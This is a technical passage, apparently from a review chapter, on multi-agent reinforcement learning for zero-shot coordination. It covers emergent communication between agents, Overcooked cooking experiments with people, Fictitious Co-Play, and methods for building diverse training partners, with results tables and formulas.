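In *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication*, Michel, Rita and colleagues (2023) give a mathematical reason why larger populations had helped so little. Suppose one speaker uses *a* for a circle and *b* for a square, while another uses *c* and *d* for the same shapes. A listener that learns all four symbols understands both speakers perfectly, so neither speaker has a reason to change. Misunderstandings would arise only if the speakers used the same symbol for different shapes, for instance if the second speaker used *a* for a square. The agents in the study could choose among roughly ten trillion messages, so such clashes were easy to avoid.

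More generally, if all speakers play with all listeners, every listener has the same best response. Write π̄(*m* | *x*) for the chance that a randomly chosen speaker sends message *m* for object *x*, and *p*(*x*) for how often that object appears. The best listener applies Bayes' rule:

$$\rho^{*}(x\mid m)=\frac{\bar{\pi}(m\mid x)\,p(x)}{\sum_{y}\bar{\pi}(m\mid y)\,p(y)}.$$

The formula depends only on the average speaker, so a population of any size has the same goal as a single pair whose speaker is a blend of all the population's speakers. A larger population may learn differently, but the goal puts no direct pressure on its speakers to agree.

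The researchers therefore changed which agents learn from which games. They treated each speaker and listener pair as one agent and trained the listener only on messages from its own speaker. Speakers still earned rewards for being understood by other agents' listeners. Those listeners could no longer learn another speaker's code, so speakers had to move towards a shared one. The researchers call this *partitioned* training.

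To test this, researchers arranged 20 agents in a ring. During training, each agent played only with itself and its two neighbours. They then tested all combinations of agents.

| Partners in the test | Photographs, standard | Photographs, partitioned | Simple attributes, standard | Simple attributes, partitioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training partners | 97.1% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| New partners | 5.4% | 96.2% | 7.8% | 40.4% |

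With standard training, the agents understood their neighbours nearly perfectly but almost none of the other agents. On photographs, accuracy was close to zero even between agents two places apart on the ring. Accuracy rose for all pairs early in this training, then fell for pairs that didn't play together once the agents began to specialise. With partitioned training, even agents on opposite sides of the ring understood each other about 95% of the time. Results for simple attributes were much weaker and varied greatly between pairs.

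Listeners in the partitioned ring did better with new speakers than those in the standard ring, even though they had learned from fewer speakers. In the standard ring, each listener learned from three speakers and could memorise all three codes. In the partitioned ring, each listener learned from only one speaker, and the speakers adapted to the listeners. Meeting several partners therefore helped only when an agent could not learn a separate response to each.

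The test partners had not trained with each other directly, but chains of neighbours linked all 20 agents, so a shared code could spread around the ring during training. Cross-play would instead pair agents from separately trained rings, which might have developed different codes.

In further experiments, every agent played with every other. Under standard training, populations of 3 and 20 agents had about the same topographic similarity, around 0.3. Under partitioned training, a population of 20 scored about 0.1 higher than a population of 5. The score fell when listeners learned from other agents' speakers, even occasionally. A later review, *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), describes the more compositional codes of larger populations as reproducing the group-size effect seen in people, who also take turns as speaker and listener.

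### Strangers from separate runs

Agents from separate runs cannot agree on a code in advance, but they can still arrive at the same one if the task makes one code better than the rest. Bullard, Meier and colleagues tried this in *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (2020), where messages took different amounts of energy to send and some meanings came up more often than others.

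Suppose that three meanings come up 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and that three messages take 1, 2 and 3 units of effort to send. If more common meanings get easier messages, the average effort is 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.5 units. The reverse assignment takes 1.8 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 2.5 units. All six possible codes allow perfect communication, but only one takes the least effort on average, so agents who have never met can choose it independently. It plays the same role as the lever worth 0.9 points in the lever game. If all the messages take the same effort, or all the meanings are equally common, the codes are tied again.

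In the experiments, speakers from separate runs learned very different codes when only the frequencies were uneven. Adding a penalty for energy use made their codes more alike and easier for strangers to understand, but the speakers still did substantially worse with strangers than with training partners.

A follow-up by Bullard, Kiela and colleagues, *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021), removes other-play's need for a designer to specify which labels are interchangeable. The agents learn this themselves, though the method still relies on penalties for sending messages and on uneven frequencies.

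### Randomising the channel

Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, trained agents to learn a new code at the start of each game instead of leading all agents to one code. Their method is the closest match to domain randomisation in this field, because it varies the code directly without training additional partners.

Each game has a teacher and a student. In the first part, both see three objects one after another, and the teacher sends one of five symbols with each. In the second part, only the teacher sees an object, and the student must identify it from one more symbol the teacher sends. A good student can learn the teacher's code in the first part and use it in the second, like the copying agent in the corridor.

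Ordinary self-play did not teach this skill. Six separately trained agents all scored perfectly with their own copies, but they settled on fixed codes and ignored the demonstration. In 30 encounters with unfamiliar partners, they averaged 39%, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

The researchers tried two ways of disturbing the channel during training. In *channel permutation*, the system shuffles the symbols before each game, so a symbol the teacher sends may reach the student as a different one, and the same substitution applies throughout the game. The student therefore has to cope with all 60 ways of giving three objects different symbols, even if the teacher never changes its code. In *message mutation*, the system sometimes replaces a single message with a random symbol. The teacher then has to notice the change and use the new symbol later.

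The table shows success with strangers on an undisturbed channel and a score from 0 to 1 for how well each role adapted to unfamiliar codes.

| Training | Success with strangers | Teacher adapts | Student adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 39% | 0 | 0 |
| All five symbols shuffled | 96% | 0 | 1 |
| 30% of messages replaced | 98% | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| All messages replaced | 49% | 1 | 1 |

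Shuffling more of the symbols helped more, but training also took longer. Replacing messages worked best at a moderate rate. When the system replaced every message, the random replacements always gave the three objects different symbols, so the teacher never had to learn to do that itself. When its messages were then left unaltered, the teacher sent ambiguous ones that even a highly adaptable student could not interpret.

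These experiments give unusually direct evidence that variety caused the improvement. Agents trained with message mutation also received extra rewards for using the code from the demonstration, but agents given those rewards without mutation still did badly with strangers. The evidence for shuffling is slightly less direct, because training was unreliable until the researchers also adjusted how the channel turned the speaker's output into distinct symbols. The mutation results come from only three agents per setting.

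The task suits the method well because strangers' codes fell within the range the student had practised with, and every game began with a complete demonstration. Many real encounters have neither advantage. Cope and Schoots expect that training many agents in a league could have a similar effect, but their method needs far fewer networks. They also point out that the number of possible codes grows exponentially with the number of objects, so in larger games a network could not memorise them all and would have to learn how to adapt.

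### Populations that draw

A larger population can by itself help strangers communicate when the medium gives them something in common. In Kim's *Drawing with Strangers* (2026), a speaker sees an image and draws a set of straight strokes, and a listener uses the drawing to choose among ten images. The correct image shows a different example of the same kind of thing the speaker saw, so copying incidental details doesn't help.

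Kim trained several populations separately and tested speakers from each with listeners from the others. This is full cross-play, a stricter test than the ring, where all the agents had trained in one connected population. Larger populations need more training, so Kim stopped training each population when its members reached the same level of accuracy with each other. Speakers and listeners from different populations understood each other substantially better when the populations were larger. Making the individual networks bigger did not bring a comparable improvement.

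As the populations grew, drawings became more varied within each population and more similar across populations. They also looked more like the images they represented. Kim argues that an agent with many partners can't rely on habits that suit only one of them, so it uses visual resemblance instead. Separate populations can all discover that a drawing should look like its subject, but they have no such reason to choose the same arbitrary symbol.

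Kim's agents had the same design and learned in the same way, and each listener learned from every speaker in its population. Similar conditions had produced little benefit when agents used symbols. Drawing probably explains the difference, although Kim's agents also had similar networks and learned from the same images, which would make it easier for them to draw and interpret things alike.

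## Overcooked: learning to cook with strangers

Two cooks who share a kitchen can see what each other is doing, so they don't need an invented code, but they still have to divide the work, keep out of each other's way and allow for a slow partner. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to test this kind of coordination. Zhang and colleagues count more than 700 papers on zero-shot coordination that have used it since. In one of the main results, Strouse and colleagues trained an agent with 96 frozen partners and no human data, and it played better with people than an agent trained with a model that imitated human play.

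### Five kitchens

Two players move around a small grid. To make and serve a soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, tip the soup into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Both players get 20 points for each soup served, whoever did the work. At each step, a player can stay still, move in one of four directions or use whatever is in front of them.

Each of the five kitchens makes coordination difficult in a different way.

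| Kitchen | What the players have to coordinate |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Movement in a tight space, where they easily block each other |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Who does what, since one player is better placed to fill pots and the other to serve |
| Coordination Ring | Whether to circle clockwise or anticlockwise |
| Forced Coordination | Passing things across a counter, since one player has the ingredients and dishes and the other has the pots |
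| Counter Circuit | Handing onions over the counter, which is faster than carrying them around it |

Coordination Ring is the corridor problem in another form, with clockwise and anticlockwise in place of left and right.

### Training with a model of human play

Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and split the recordings in half. They trained a neural network on each half to predict a person's next action from the current situation, a method called *behaviour cloning*. They used one of these models as a partner for training agents and kept the other for testing them.

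Agents trained by self-play scored very well with copies of themselves, but with the held-out human model they struggled to match a network that only imitated people. Three agents that trained together by population-based training had the same problem. An agent trained with the first human model did much better. The held-out model's mistakes cannot fully explain the self-play agents' lower scores with it, because a reference agent trained with that model scored far higher.

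In most kitchens, an agent that trained with a human model from the start left the work to the model, which could already cook, and never learned to cook well itself. The researchers therefore began with self-play and gradually switched to the human model. A single human model can also be too narrow. In two kitchens, they tested a planning program that searched for the best actions based on a prediction of its partner's moves. It did well when it had an exact model of its partner. When it planned with one human model but played with the other, the pair often got stuck in loops, even though both models came from the same set of recordings.

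The researchers then paired 60 people with the agents. The agent trained with a human model outscored the other two in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the remaining two. This analysis left out 41 games, many because the person seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooking. With the uncooperative games included, the human-model agent's lead over self-play fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.06), but its lead over population-based training remained significant.

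The self-play agents' habits were easy to see. In Asymmetric Advantages, they used only the top pot and waited for a soup from it while their partner filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, they moved in only one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. People learned to work around such habits during a game, which may be why the differences between agents were smaller with people than with the human model.

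Carroll and colleagues suggested training with several human models at once, which they described as a variant of domain randomisation. Each model could be inaccurate, as long as the models together covered the range of human behaviour. Two years later, Strouse and colleagues used no human data in training.

### Fictitious Co-Play, step by step

Their method, *Fictitious Co-Play*, has two stages. In the first, 32 agents train separately by self-play. They differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting values of their networks. The researchers train each agent for a billion steps, save a checkpoint every ten million, and keep three: the untrained network, the finished agent, and the one whose score came closest to half the finished agent's. This gives a pool of 96 partners from 32 training runs.

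In the second stage, all 96 partners are frozen and a new agent trains with them, meeting one at random in each game. It learns a best response to the whole pool:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\frac{1}{96}\sum_{i=1}^{32}\;\sum_{c\,\in\,\{\text{start},\,\text{half},\,\text{end}\}} J(\pi,\rho_{i,c}),$$

where ρ*ᵢ,c* is checkpoint *c* of agent *i*. The new agent's network has a memory, so what happens early in a game can affect how it plays later. This gives it the means to identify its partner, as the copying agent does in the corridor.

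Agents trained from different seeds can settle on different conventions. Zhang and colleagues found such differences in a pool of eight self-play agents trained from separate seeds in many kitchens. In the same corner of Coordination Ring, holding an onion, some agents tended to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. If each run were equally likely to settle on either direction, four agents would all share a direction one time in eight, and 32 agents about once in two billion. A pool is more likely to miss rare habits. A habit that only one run in twenty develops would be missing from 81% of pools with four seeds and from 19% of pools with 32.

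The checkpoints differ in skill. The untrained network contributes almost nothing and gets in the way, the half-trained one helps slowly, and the fully trained one is an expert. An agent that will play with people needs to handle all three, because some people have never played the game before.

When two agents learn together, either can adapt, so a clash over direction may end with the partner changing its habit. A frozen partner never changes, so the learner has to adapt. If the partners in the pool prefer different directions, the learner can improve only by following whichever partner it is with.

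### Why agents that learn together become alike

Strouse and colleagues compared Fictitious Co-Play with population play, in which 32 agents learned at the same time in random pairs. Fictitious Co-Play also used 32 seeds, but nothing in population play kept the agents different from one another.

Suppose that 17 of 32 agents in the corridor keep left and 15 keep right. Against a random member of the population, an agent that keeps left passes 53% of the time and one that keeps right passes 47% of the time. In general, if a share *q* of the population keeps left, the advantage of keeping left is

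$$q-(1-q)=2q-1,$$

which is positive as soon as *q* exceeds one half. Agents on the right therefore gain by switching, and each switch increases the advantage for the rest. The population ends up with a single convention, after which its members have nothing to gain from being able to follow the other one. In rock-paper-scissors the pressure runs the other way, because a popular move rewards anyone who plays the move that beats it. If the 32 agents had trained separately and then been frozen, the split of 17 to 15 would have lasted for as long as the learner trained.

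Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2020) had already reported this pattern in *Investigating Partner Diversification Methods in Cooperative Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They found that population-based training and random sampling of partners did not reliably produce variety in fully cooperative tasks, whereas using partners trained in advance was a simple and effective way to get it.

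Strouse and colleagues found that population play still significantly outperformed self-play. They suspect that the population in the 2019 study did badly partly because it had only three members.

### Which kind of variety mattered

To find out which differences in the pool helped, the researchers removed or added some of them and trained a new version of the agent each time. One version trained with only the 32 finished agents. Another kept the earlier checkpoints but used partners with four network designs, with or without memory and with wide or narrow layers. A third used the varied designs without the earlier checkpoints.

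Each version played with three groups of held-out partners: a model of human play, 60 self-play agents of varied design and skill, and untrained networks. The table shows the average number of soups per game across the five kitchens.

| Test partner | Full method | No earlier checkpoints | Varied designs added | Varied designs, no earlier checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human model | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
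| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained networks | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Removing the checkpoints more than halved the score with the human model. It also reduced the pool from 96 partners to 32, but a separate test shows that the smaller pool was not the main reason for the drop. In that test, the researchers repeated the full method with different numbers of seeds, keeping three checkpoints of each.

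| Seeds | Partners in the pool | Soups with the human model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 24 | 9.1 |
| 16 | 48 | 10.2 |
| 32 | 96 | 10.6 |
| 64 | 192 | 10.4 |
| 128 | 384 | 10.8 |

Training with twelve partners of mixed skill worked far better than training with 32 experts, which led to a score of only 4.7. Going from four seeds to 32 added 2.2 soups, and further seeds added almost nothing. In this game, then, variety in skill contributed more than variety in conventions.

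Varied network designs helped only when the earlier checkpoints were missing. The designs may have been a weak substitute for the checkpoints, since a narrow network without memory probably cooks less well than a wide network with memory.

Two of the three groups of test partners, the self-play agents and the untrained networks, were less demanding because they came from the same procedure as the training pool, with new seeds. The full Fictitious Co-Play method had therefore practised with very similar partners. The third group, the human model, came from a different source. Fictitious Co-Play played better with it than even the agent that had trained with another human model. It also beat that agent, self-play and population play when partnered with the other two groups.

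### Cooking with 114 people

Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute games, four in each kitchen, with a random sequence of agents. After every second game, they said which of their last two partners they preferred and how strongly. They earned a bonus of ten cents for each soup. The average bonus was $6.74, or between three and four soups per game across all the agents.

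Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent served the most soups on average and did at least as well as the other teams in every kitchen. The agent's lead was 7.8 standard errors over the agent trained with a human model, 8.2 over population play and 12.3 over self-play. The standard error measures how far chance alone typically moves such a difference. People also served significantly fewer soups with the version trained without earlier checkpoints, which confirms the most important result from the tests with artificial partners.

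Participants preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to every other agent, though only narrowly to the one trained with a human model (*p* = 0.047). They liked the agent trained with a human model better than the population-play agent, although they served about as many soups with either, so their preferences did not depend only on the score.

The recordings suggest why some partners worked better. The Fictitious Co-Play agent moved in 35% of time steps, more than any other agent in every kitchen except Forced Coordination. The researchers take this as a sign that it collided with people less often. People rarely moved, and the Fictitious Co-Play agent had trained with partners who stand still, whereas self-play and population-play agents had little experience of them. One participant said that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while the others stayed stuck until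 the participant moved out of the way.

In kitchens with two pots, the agent used its preferred pot 55.5% of the time. People divided their use almost as evenly, but the other agents strongly favoured one pot. Carroll and colleagues had noticed the same fixed habit in their self-play agents. These comparisons are consistent with the agent having learned to adapt, but they come from an exploratory analysis that did not test that explanation.

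The study also doesn't show that human data are useless. The agent trained with a human model had a single partner, built from half of the five games recorded in each kitchen. The 2019 study used half of about 16 games. In two of the five kitchens, the human models played poorly. Fictitious Co-Play therefore beat training with one rough imitation of people, and a pool of many human models might have done better. Strouse and colleagues propose combining the two approaches. They cite a 2021 study by Knott and colleagues in which agents trained with several human models cooperated more reliably with agents they hadn't met in training.

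### Unfamiliar partners or unfamiliar situations

An agent can fail with a stranger even when their conventions are compatible. The stranger may leave a dish on an unusual counter or arrive a moment late, creating a situation the agent never met in training. Carroll and colleagues considered whether their human model helped only because it behaved erratically and led the learner into more situations. They thought this unlikely, since neither population-based training nor planning had solved the problem, but they did not rule it out.

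In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with ten self-play agents per kitchen. During training, they regularly paired the agents with one another and saved every tenth situation from those games. Each agent then continued in self-play, starting its games from randomly chosen saved situations. No agent learned from a game with another agent. The table shows average points per game, with each soup worth 20 points.

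| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play, with own copy | Ordinary self-play, with strangers | Varied starting situations, with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

In the first two kitchens, strangers already had no trouble. In the other three, varying the starting situations in training recovered most of the loss, even without varied partners. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked mainly tests whether an agent can handle unfamiliar situations and is a poor test of coordination. Conventions probably still played some part. In Coordination Ring, the retrained agents scored 269 with copies of themselves, 71 points more than with strangers, as one would expect if some pairs still disagreed about direction.

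Untrained and half-trained partners may therefore have helped mainly by exposing the learner to more situations, since they leave things in odd places and block the way at odd moments. That would make the pool even more like a randomised simulator and explain why checkpoints mattered more than seeds in the ablations. But the experiment paired agents only with other agents, so it doesn't show how well varied starting situations would prepare an agent for people. Carroll's team had also wondered whether self-play in many kitchens would force an agent to learn more general habits, an idea that *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) takes up.

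### What the pool leaves out

Strouse and colleagues point out that someone still has to train and select the partners by hand, which takes time and can build the researchers' own biases into the pool. More complex games might need unrealistically many seeds to cover the important strategies. Their agent also learned one task with a known and fixed reward. If people care about something other than the number of soups, the agent has no way to find out and may be a poor partner.

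Later tests exposed the kind of gaps they had expected. In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with their own version of Fictitious Co-Play and paired it with four scripted cooks, each with a distinct behaviour. In all five training runs, the agent scored zero with at least one of them. Averaged over the four partners, it put practically no onions in the pot and mostly collected and served soup. Agents in self-play have to get the whole job done, so self-play is unlikely to produce a partner that sticks to one part of the job whatever happens. Several newer methods therefore build or select partners specifically for their differences.

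Fictitious Co-Play also did poorly when players had to exchange information. Gessler and colleagues designed six kitchens with hidden recipes, where a player may have to learn from their partner which soup to make. Fictitious Co-Play agents from separate training runs scored between 1 and 46 points together, while ordinary self-play agents scored roughly 145 to 194 with their own copies. Fictitious Co-Play still had the best score with strangers of the four methods tested in four kitchens, but the worst in the other two. The researchers used a fairly small pool of training partners and think a larger one might help. The agents had also trained only with frozen partners, so they had no experience with a partner that was trying to adapt to them.

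## Overcooked after 2021: more diverse partners, with better and worse results

Apart from keeping early checkpoints, Fictitious Co-Play leaves the differences between its partners to chance. Later researchers tried to create useful differences deliberately, by rewarding partners for acting differently, for being incompatible with one another or for pursuing goals of their own. These methods usually train better cooks than self-play does. But some ways of making a pool more diverse do not help, and in one experiment the agent trained with the pool whose behaviour varied most was the worst partner.

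### Rewarding varied actions

Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, reward agents for choosing actions that the pool as a whole rarely chooses. Their method uses *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable a choice is. Entropy is zero if an agent always takes the same action in a given situation, and highest if it takes every action equally often. The researchers average the policies of the *n* agents in the pool,

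$$\bar{\pi}(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i(a\mid s),$$

and train each agent on its ordinary reward *R* plus a bonus:

$$R(s,a)-\alpha\log\bar{\pi}(a\mid s).$$

The setting α controls the size of the bonus. An action that the average agent takes 90% of the time earns about 0.1α, and one that it takes 10% of the time earns 2.3α.

Zhao and colleagues started from a fuller measure of diversity: the average difference between every pair of agents plus each agent's own entropy. The number of pairs grows with the square of the pool size, and the pairwise differences have no upper limit, which can make training unstable. The researchers prove that the entropy of the average policy is never larger than the fuller measure, so they can safely raise that entropy instead.

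However, the average policy doesn't show whether partners differ from each other or each act randomly. If two cooks stand at a corner of Coordination Ring, and one always goes clockwise while the other always goes anticlockwise, their average policy is an even split, with an entropy of 0.69. The average is the same if both toss a coin each time. A learner can work out which way a cook with a fixed habit goes and follow, but it can't learn to predict a coin toss.

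In the researchers' video, agents trained with the bonus follow less predictable routes, and one puts an onion down in a random spot. With the largest bonus, entropy in Counter Circuit rose from 0.99 to 1.791. The maximum for six actions is 1.792 (assuming the usual natural logarithms), so the average agent was choosing almost at random.

The researchers then train a new agent with the pool. The agent plays more games with the partners it scores worst with, much as in AlphaStar's league. At the simplest setting, an agent with three partners would play half its games with the hardest, a third with the next and a sixth with the easiest.

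When paired with a model of human play, this agent outscored agents trained with five other methods in all five original kitchens. Removing either the entropy bonus or the extra games with hard partners lowered its score. The comparison tested small pools, since this agent's pool came from only five agents, with three checkpoints of each, and the competing version of Fictitious Co-Play used ten, whereas Strouse and colleagues had used 32.

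The researchers also tested the agent with people recruited online. On average, it scored higher with them than agents trained by self-play, population-based training, Fictitious Co-Play or a method that rewards differences between whole sequences of play. It and a human partner scored about as well as two people playing together. The test compared only complete methods, so it does not show how much of the lead came from the varied pool and how much from practising with hard partners.

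### Different routes to the same place

Two partners can act very differently and still need the same help. Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, call these *superficial differences*. In their example, an agent and its partner earn a reward if they meet at the same one of two landmarks. A pool of partners that take different winding routes to landmark A looks diverse, but an agent trained with it only has to go to A. The agent has to watch its partner if the pool has one partner heading for A and another for B.

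A better test of whether two conventions differ is to swap partners between them and see whether the score falls. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, built this test into a training method called CoMeDi. It trains conventions one at a time. Each new policy π*ₙ* must score well with its own copy but badly with π*, the existing policy that suits it best:

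$$\max_{\pi_n}\; J(\pi_n,\pi_n)-\alpha\,J(\pi_n,\pi^{*})+\beta\,J_M(\pi_n,\pi^{*}).$$

The last term, explained below, discourages sabotage. In the corridor example, without this term and with α set to 1, a second policy gets 10 − 10 = 0 if it keeps left like the first, and 10 − 0 = 10 if it keeps right.

Sarkar's team compared the two ideas of diversity in a small game where players choose left or right several times without seeing each other's choices. Many sequences lead to one prize, and any two policies that reach it work together. Only one convention leads to the other prize, and it is incompatible with the rest. A method that rewarded different actions typically found several routes to the first prize and missed the other. When the team trained two conventions with CoMeDi, the second convention consistently reached the other prize.

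The best-response method of Rahman and colleagues (2022) also uses scores to measure diversity. It trains each partner with its own responder, an agent that learns to play well with that partner. The aim is for each partner to score well with its own responder and badly with the others. In simulated tests, agents trained with these pools did better with skilled, unfamiliar partners than agents trained with pools built by rewarding varied actions or routes.

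### Partners that sabotage strangers

Rewarding incompatibility has a loophole, because a policy that can recognise its own copy can get a low score with strangers by refusing to cooperate with them. In one of Sarkar's examples, a cook puts a plate in an odd place at the start of the game, and its copy would pick the plate up. If the plate stays there, the cook treats its partner as a stranger and ruins the game. Sarkar and colleagues call such a signal a *handshake*. It lowers the score only slightly when the cook plays with its copy, and it can make two nearly identical ways of cooking look incompatible.

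A partner like this is also hard to learn from. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (Rahman, Cui and Stone, 2023), a later paper on the same problem, points out that a learner gets a good score only if it happens to perform the expected sequence of actions.

CoMeDi addresses this with *mixed-play*. For a random length of time at the start of a game, each action comes either from play between copies or from play with a stranger. The policy then plays the rest of the game with its copy and tries to maximise the score. It can no longer conclude from a missed handshake that its partner is a stranger, so sabotage would also lower its score in games where it should cooperate. In the formula, *J*ₘ is the score from these games and β is its weight.

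The researchers tested the remedy in a game where two players move along a line of five positions. They score when they land on the same position, and stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. An ordinary self-play policy that had learned to favour the right scored only 0.38 with a scripted partner that favoured the left. The researchers then trained a second convention with different weights on mixed-play.

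| Weight on mixed-play (β) | Score with own copy | Score with first convention | Games with first convention in which a player stepped off | Score with left-favouring partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | −0.39 | 16% | 1.13 |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0% | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0% | 1.38 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0% | 1.23 |

Without mixed-play, the second convention was the least compatible with the first, so it would count as the most diverse, but it was also the worst partner for the left-favouring player. An intermediate weight worked best. At a weight of 1, the second convention copied the first one's moves in 24% of games.

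Sarkar and colleagues then tested agents with 25 people in Coordination Ring. All but the self-play agent learned to play well with copies of themselves while imitating the conventions in a pool. The CoMeDi agent averaged 3.68, a CoMeDi agent without mixed-play 2.48, an agent trained on varied actions 2.24 and the self-play agent 2.08. People averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner. The two CoMeDi agents differed only in whether their pools had the mixed-play safeguard, so the gap between them is good evidence that sabotage makes a pool less useful. The study did not test a Fictitious Co-Play agent.

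The researchers also checked which of CoMeDi's eight conventions people's play resembled. Of the situations that clearly matched one convention, about half matched the first, which came from ordinary self-play, 25% matched the third, and 15% matched the eighth. Three conventions matched almost none. Most of the 25 people therefore used only a small part of the variety in the pool, but five mainly followed a convention that self-play alone had not found.

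### Partners that want something else

People may have goals besides serving as many soups as possible. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, build partners with such goals. A person who likes tomatoes, for example, may keep putting them in the pot even when onion soup would earn points faster. An agent trained only with partners that have learned to make onion soup may spoil this person's tomato soup by adding an onion.

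In their method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, each biased partner has its own reward:

$$r_w(s,a)=\sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(s,a).$$

Here φₖ records whether event *k* has just happened, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup, and *w*ₖ is the value the partner puts on it. A partner with a large positive weight for tomatoes and a negative one for onions will try to cook with tomatoes. The researchers draw the weights at random and train each biased partner alongside an agent that receives the game's normal reward. They then select a varied set of the biased partners and add ordinary ones to the pool.

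Unlike a bonus for unusual actions, this method produces partners with a consistent purpose that a learner can recognise. It also produces behaviour that self-play doesn't reward, such as filling pots but never serving. However, someone has to list the relevant events in advance. If the list includes tomatoes but not the choice of counter, the pool will have no partners that strongly prefer particular counters.

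### One partner for each best response

How many partners does a pool need? Rahman and colleagues (2023) answer this with the *minimum coverage set*. A coverage set *C* contains at least one best response to every possible partner ρ:

$$\text{for every } \rho \text{ there is a } \pi\in C \text{ with } J(\pi,\rho)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\rho).$$

The set is minimal if removing any policy would leave some partner without a best response in the set. The ideal training pool then needs, for each policy in the set, one partner to which that policy is the best response.

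In the corridor, if strangers always keep to one side, the minimum coverage set is "always left" and "always right", so two training partners are enough. But if a stranger may follow any fixed sequence of sides over ten rounds, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences, each with a different best response. The number of partners needed therefore depends heavily on which strangers the designer expects.

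The idea also explains why early checkpoints helped Strouse's agent so much. An agent's best response is to share the work with an expert, but to do all the work and keep out of the way when its partner is untrained.

Computing the full set is impractical in most games, so Rahman's team look for a limited number of its members. They train partners ρ*ᵢ* and responders π*ᵢ* in pairs and require each pair to beat every mismatched combination by a small margin τ:

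$$J(\pi_i,\rho_i)\ge J(\pi_j,\rho_i)+\tau,\qquad J(\pi_i,\rho_i)\ge J(\pi_i,\rho_j)+\tau .$$

Pushing mismatched scores as low as possible can favour partners that sabotage strangers, and a fixed margin avoids this. Suppose each of two partners scores 10 with its own responder, but the second also scores 9 with the first one's responder. A method that minimises mismatched scores would give the second partner a value of 10 − 9 = 1, and a partner that sabotages strangers a value of 10 − 0 = 10. With a margin of 0.5, the second partner qualifies as it is, because its two scores differ by 1. In simulated two-player games, agents trained on these pools coped with unfamiliar partners in a wider range of games than agents from earlier incompatibility methods did.

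### The most varied pool and the worst partner

In the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues tested whether greater behavioural diversity leads to better coordination. They used *quality diversity*, a search method that tries to fill a grid of possible behaviours with the best example of each. The grid had 1,000 cells, defined by how many onions a cook picked up, how many dishes it picked up and how many ingredients it put in the pot. The search tried 25,000 teams, all made by changing the last layer of one trained network, and swapped partners between teams.

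The researchers compared this pool with four others of 36 agents each. They trained a new agent on each pool in the same way, with three random seeds, and tested it in six kitchens with simulated partners it had not trained with. The table gives averages over the kitchens.

| Training pool | Variation in skill | Variety of tasks done | Points lost when the partner changes | Score with held-out partners |
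|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 16.4 | 7.5 | 11.8 | 0.38 |
| Maximum Entropy | 17.0 | 6.7 | 9.8 | 0.47 |
| Varied sequences of play | 16.2 | 7.2 | 6.6 | 0.46 |
| Hidden preferences (Yu and colleagues) | 14.3 | 8.6 | 32.8 | 0.51 |
| Quality diversity | 4.8 | 10.3 | −8.6 | 0.24 |

The quality-diversity pool had the greatest variety of tasks and the lowest score. Across the five pools, the rank correlation between variety of tasks and score was −0.4. Variation in skill was also a poor predictor of score, with a correlation of 0.3.

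The fourth column comes from a test of whether the agent adapts to its partner. Halfway through a game, the researchers replaced the agent's training partner with another from the pool. In the corridor, a copying agent that had settled on its first partner's side would lose five rounds if the new partner kept to the other side, whereas an agent that always keeps left would lose nothing on average. The agent trained on the quality-diversity pool did slightly better after a change of partner, so it had probably learned to play much the same way with every partner.

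This measure had a correlation of 0.7 with the scores, and Hedayatian and colleagues conclude that a pool should make partners easy to model. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only five pools. If the two rankings were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation at least this high about 12% of the time.

The result also does not show that variety of tasks is harmful in itself, because the pools differed in other ways. The quality-diversity pool had far less variation in skill, since the other pools included early checkpoints. The pool built from hidden preferences had the second-greatest variety of tasks and the best score, but it had an advantage because the researchers made their test partners with a very similar procedure.

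### Specialist partners

An agent can learn to recognise its partners only if each behaves consistently. Charakorn and colleagues make this argument in *Diversity Is Not All You Need* (2024), which holds that a good pool needs specialists as well as diversity. They measure both with mutual information, which indicates how much a partner's behaviour reveals about which partner it is. For a single choice of action, this is the entropy of the average policy minus the average entropy of the individual policies:

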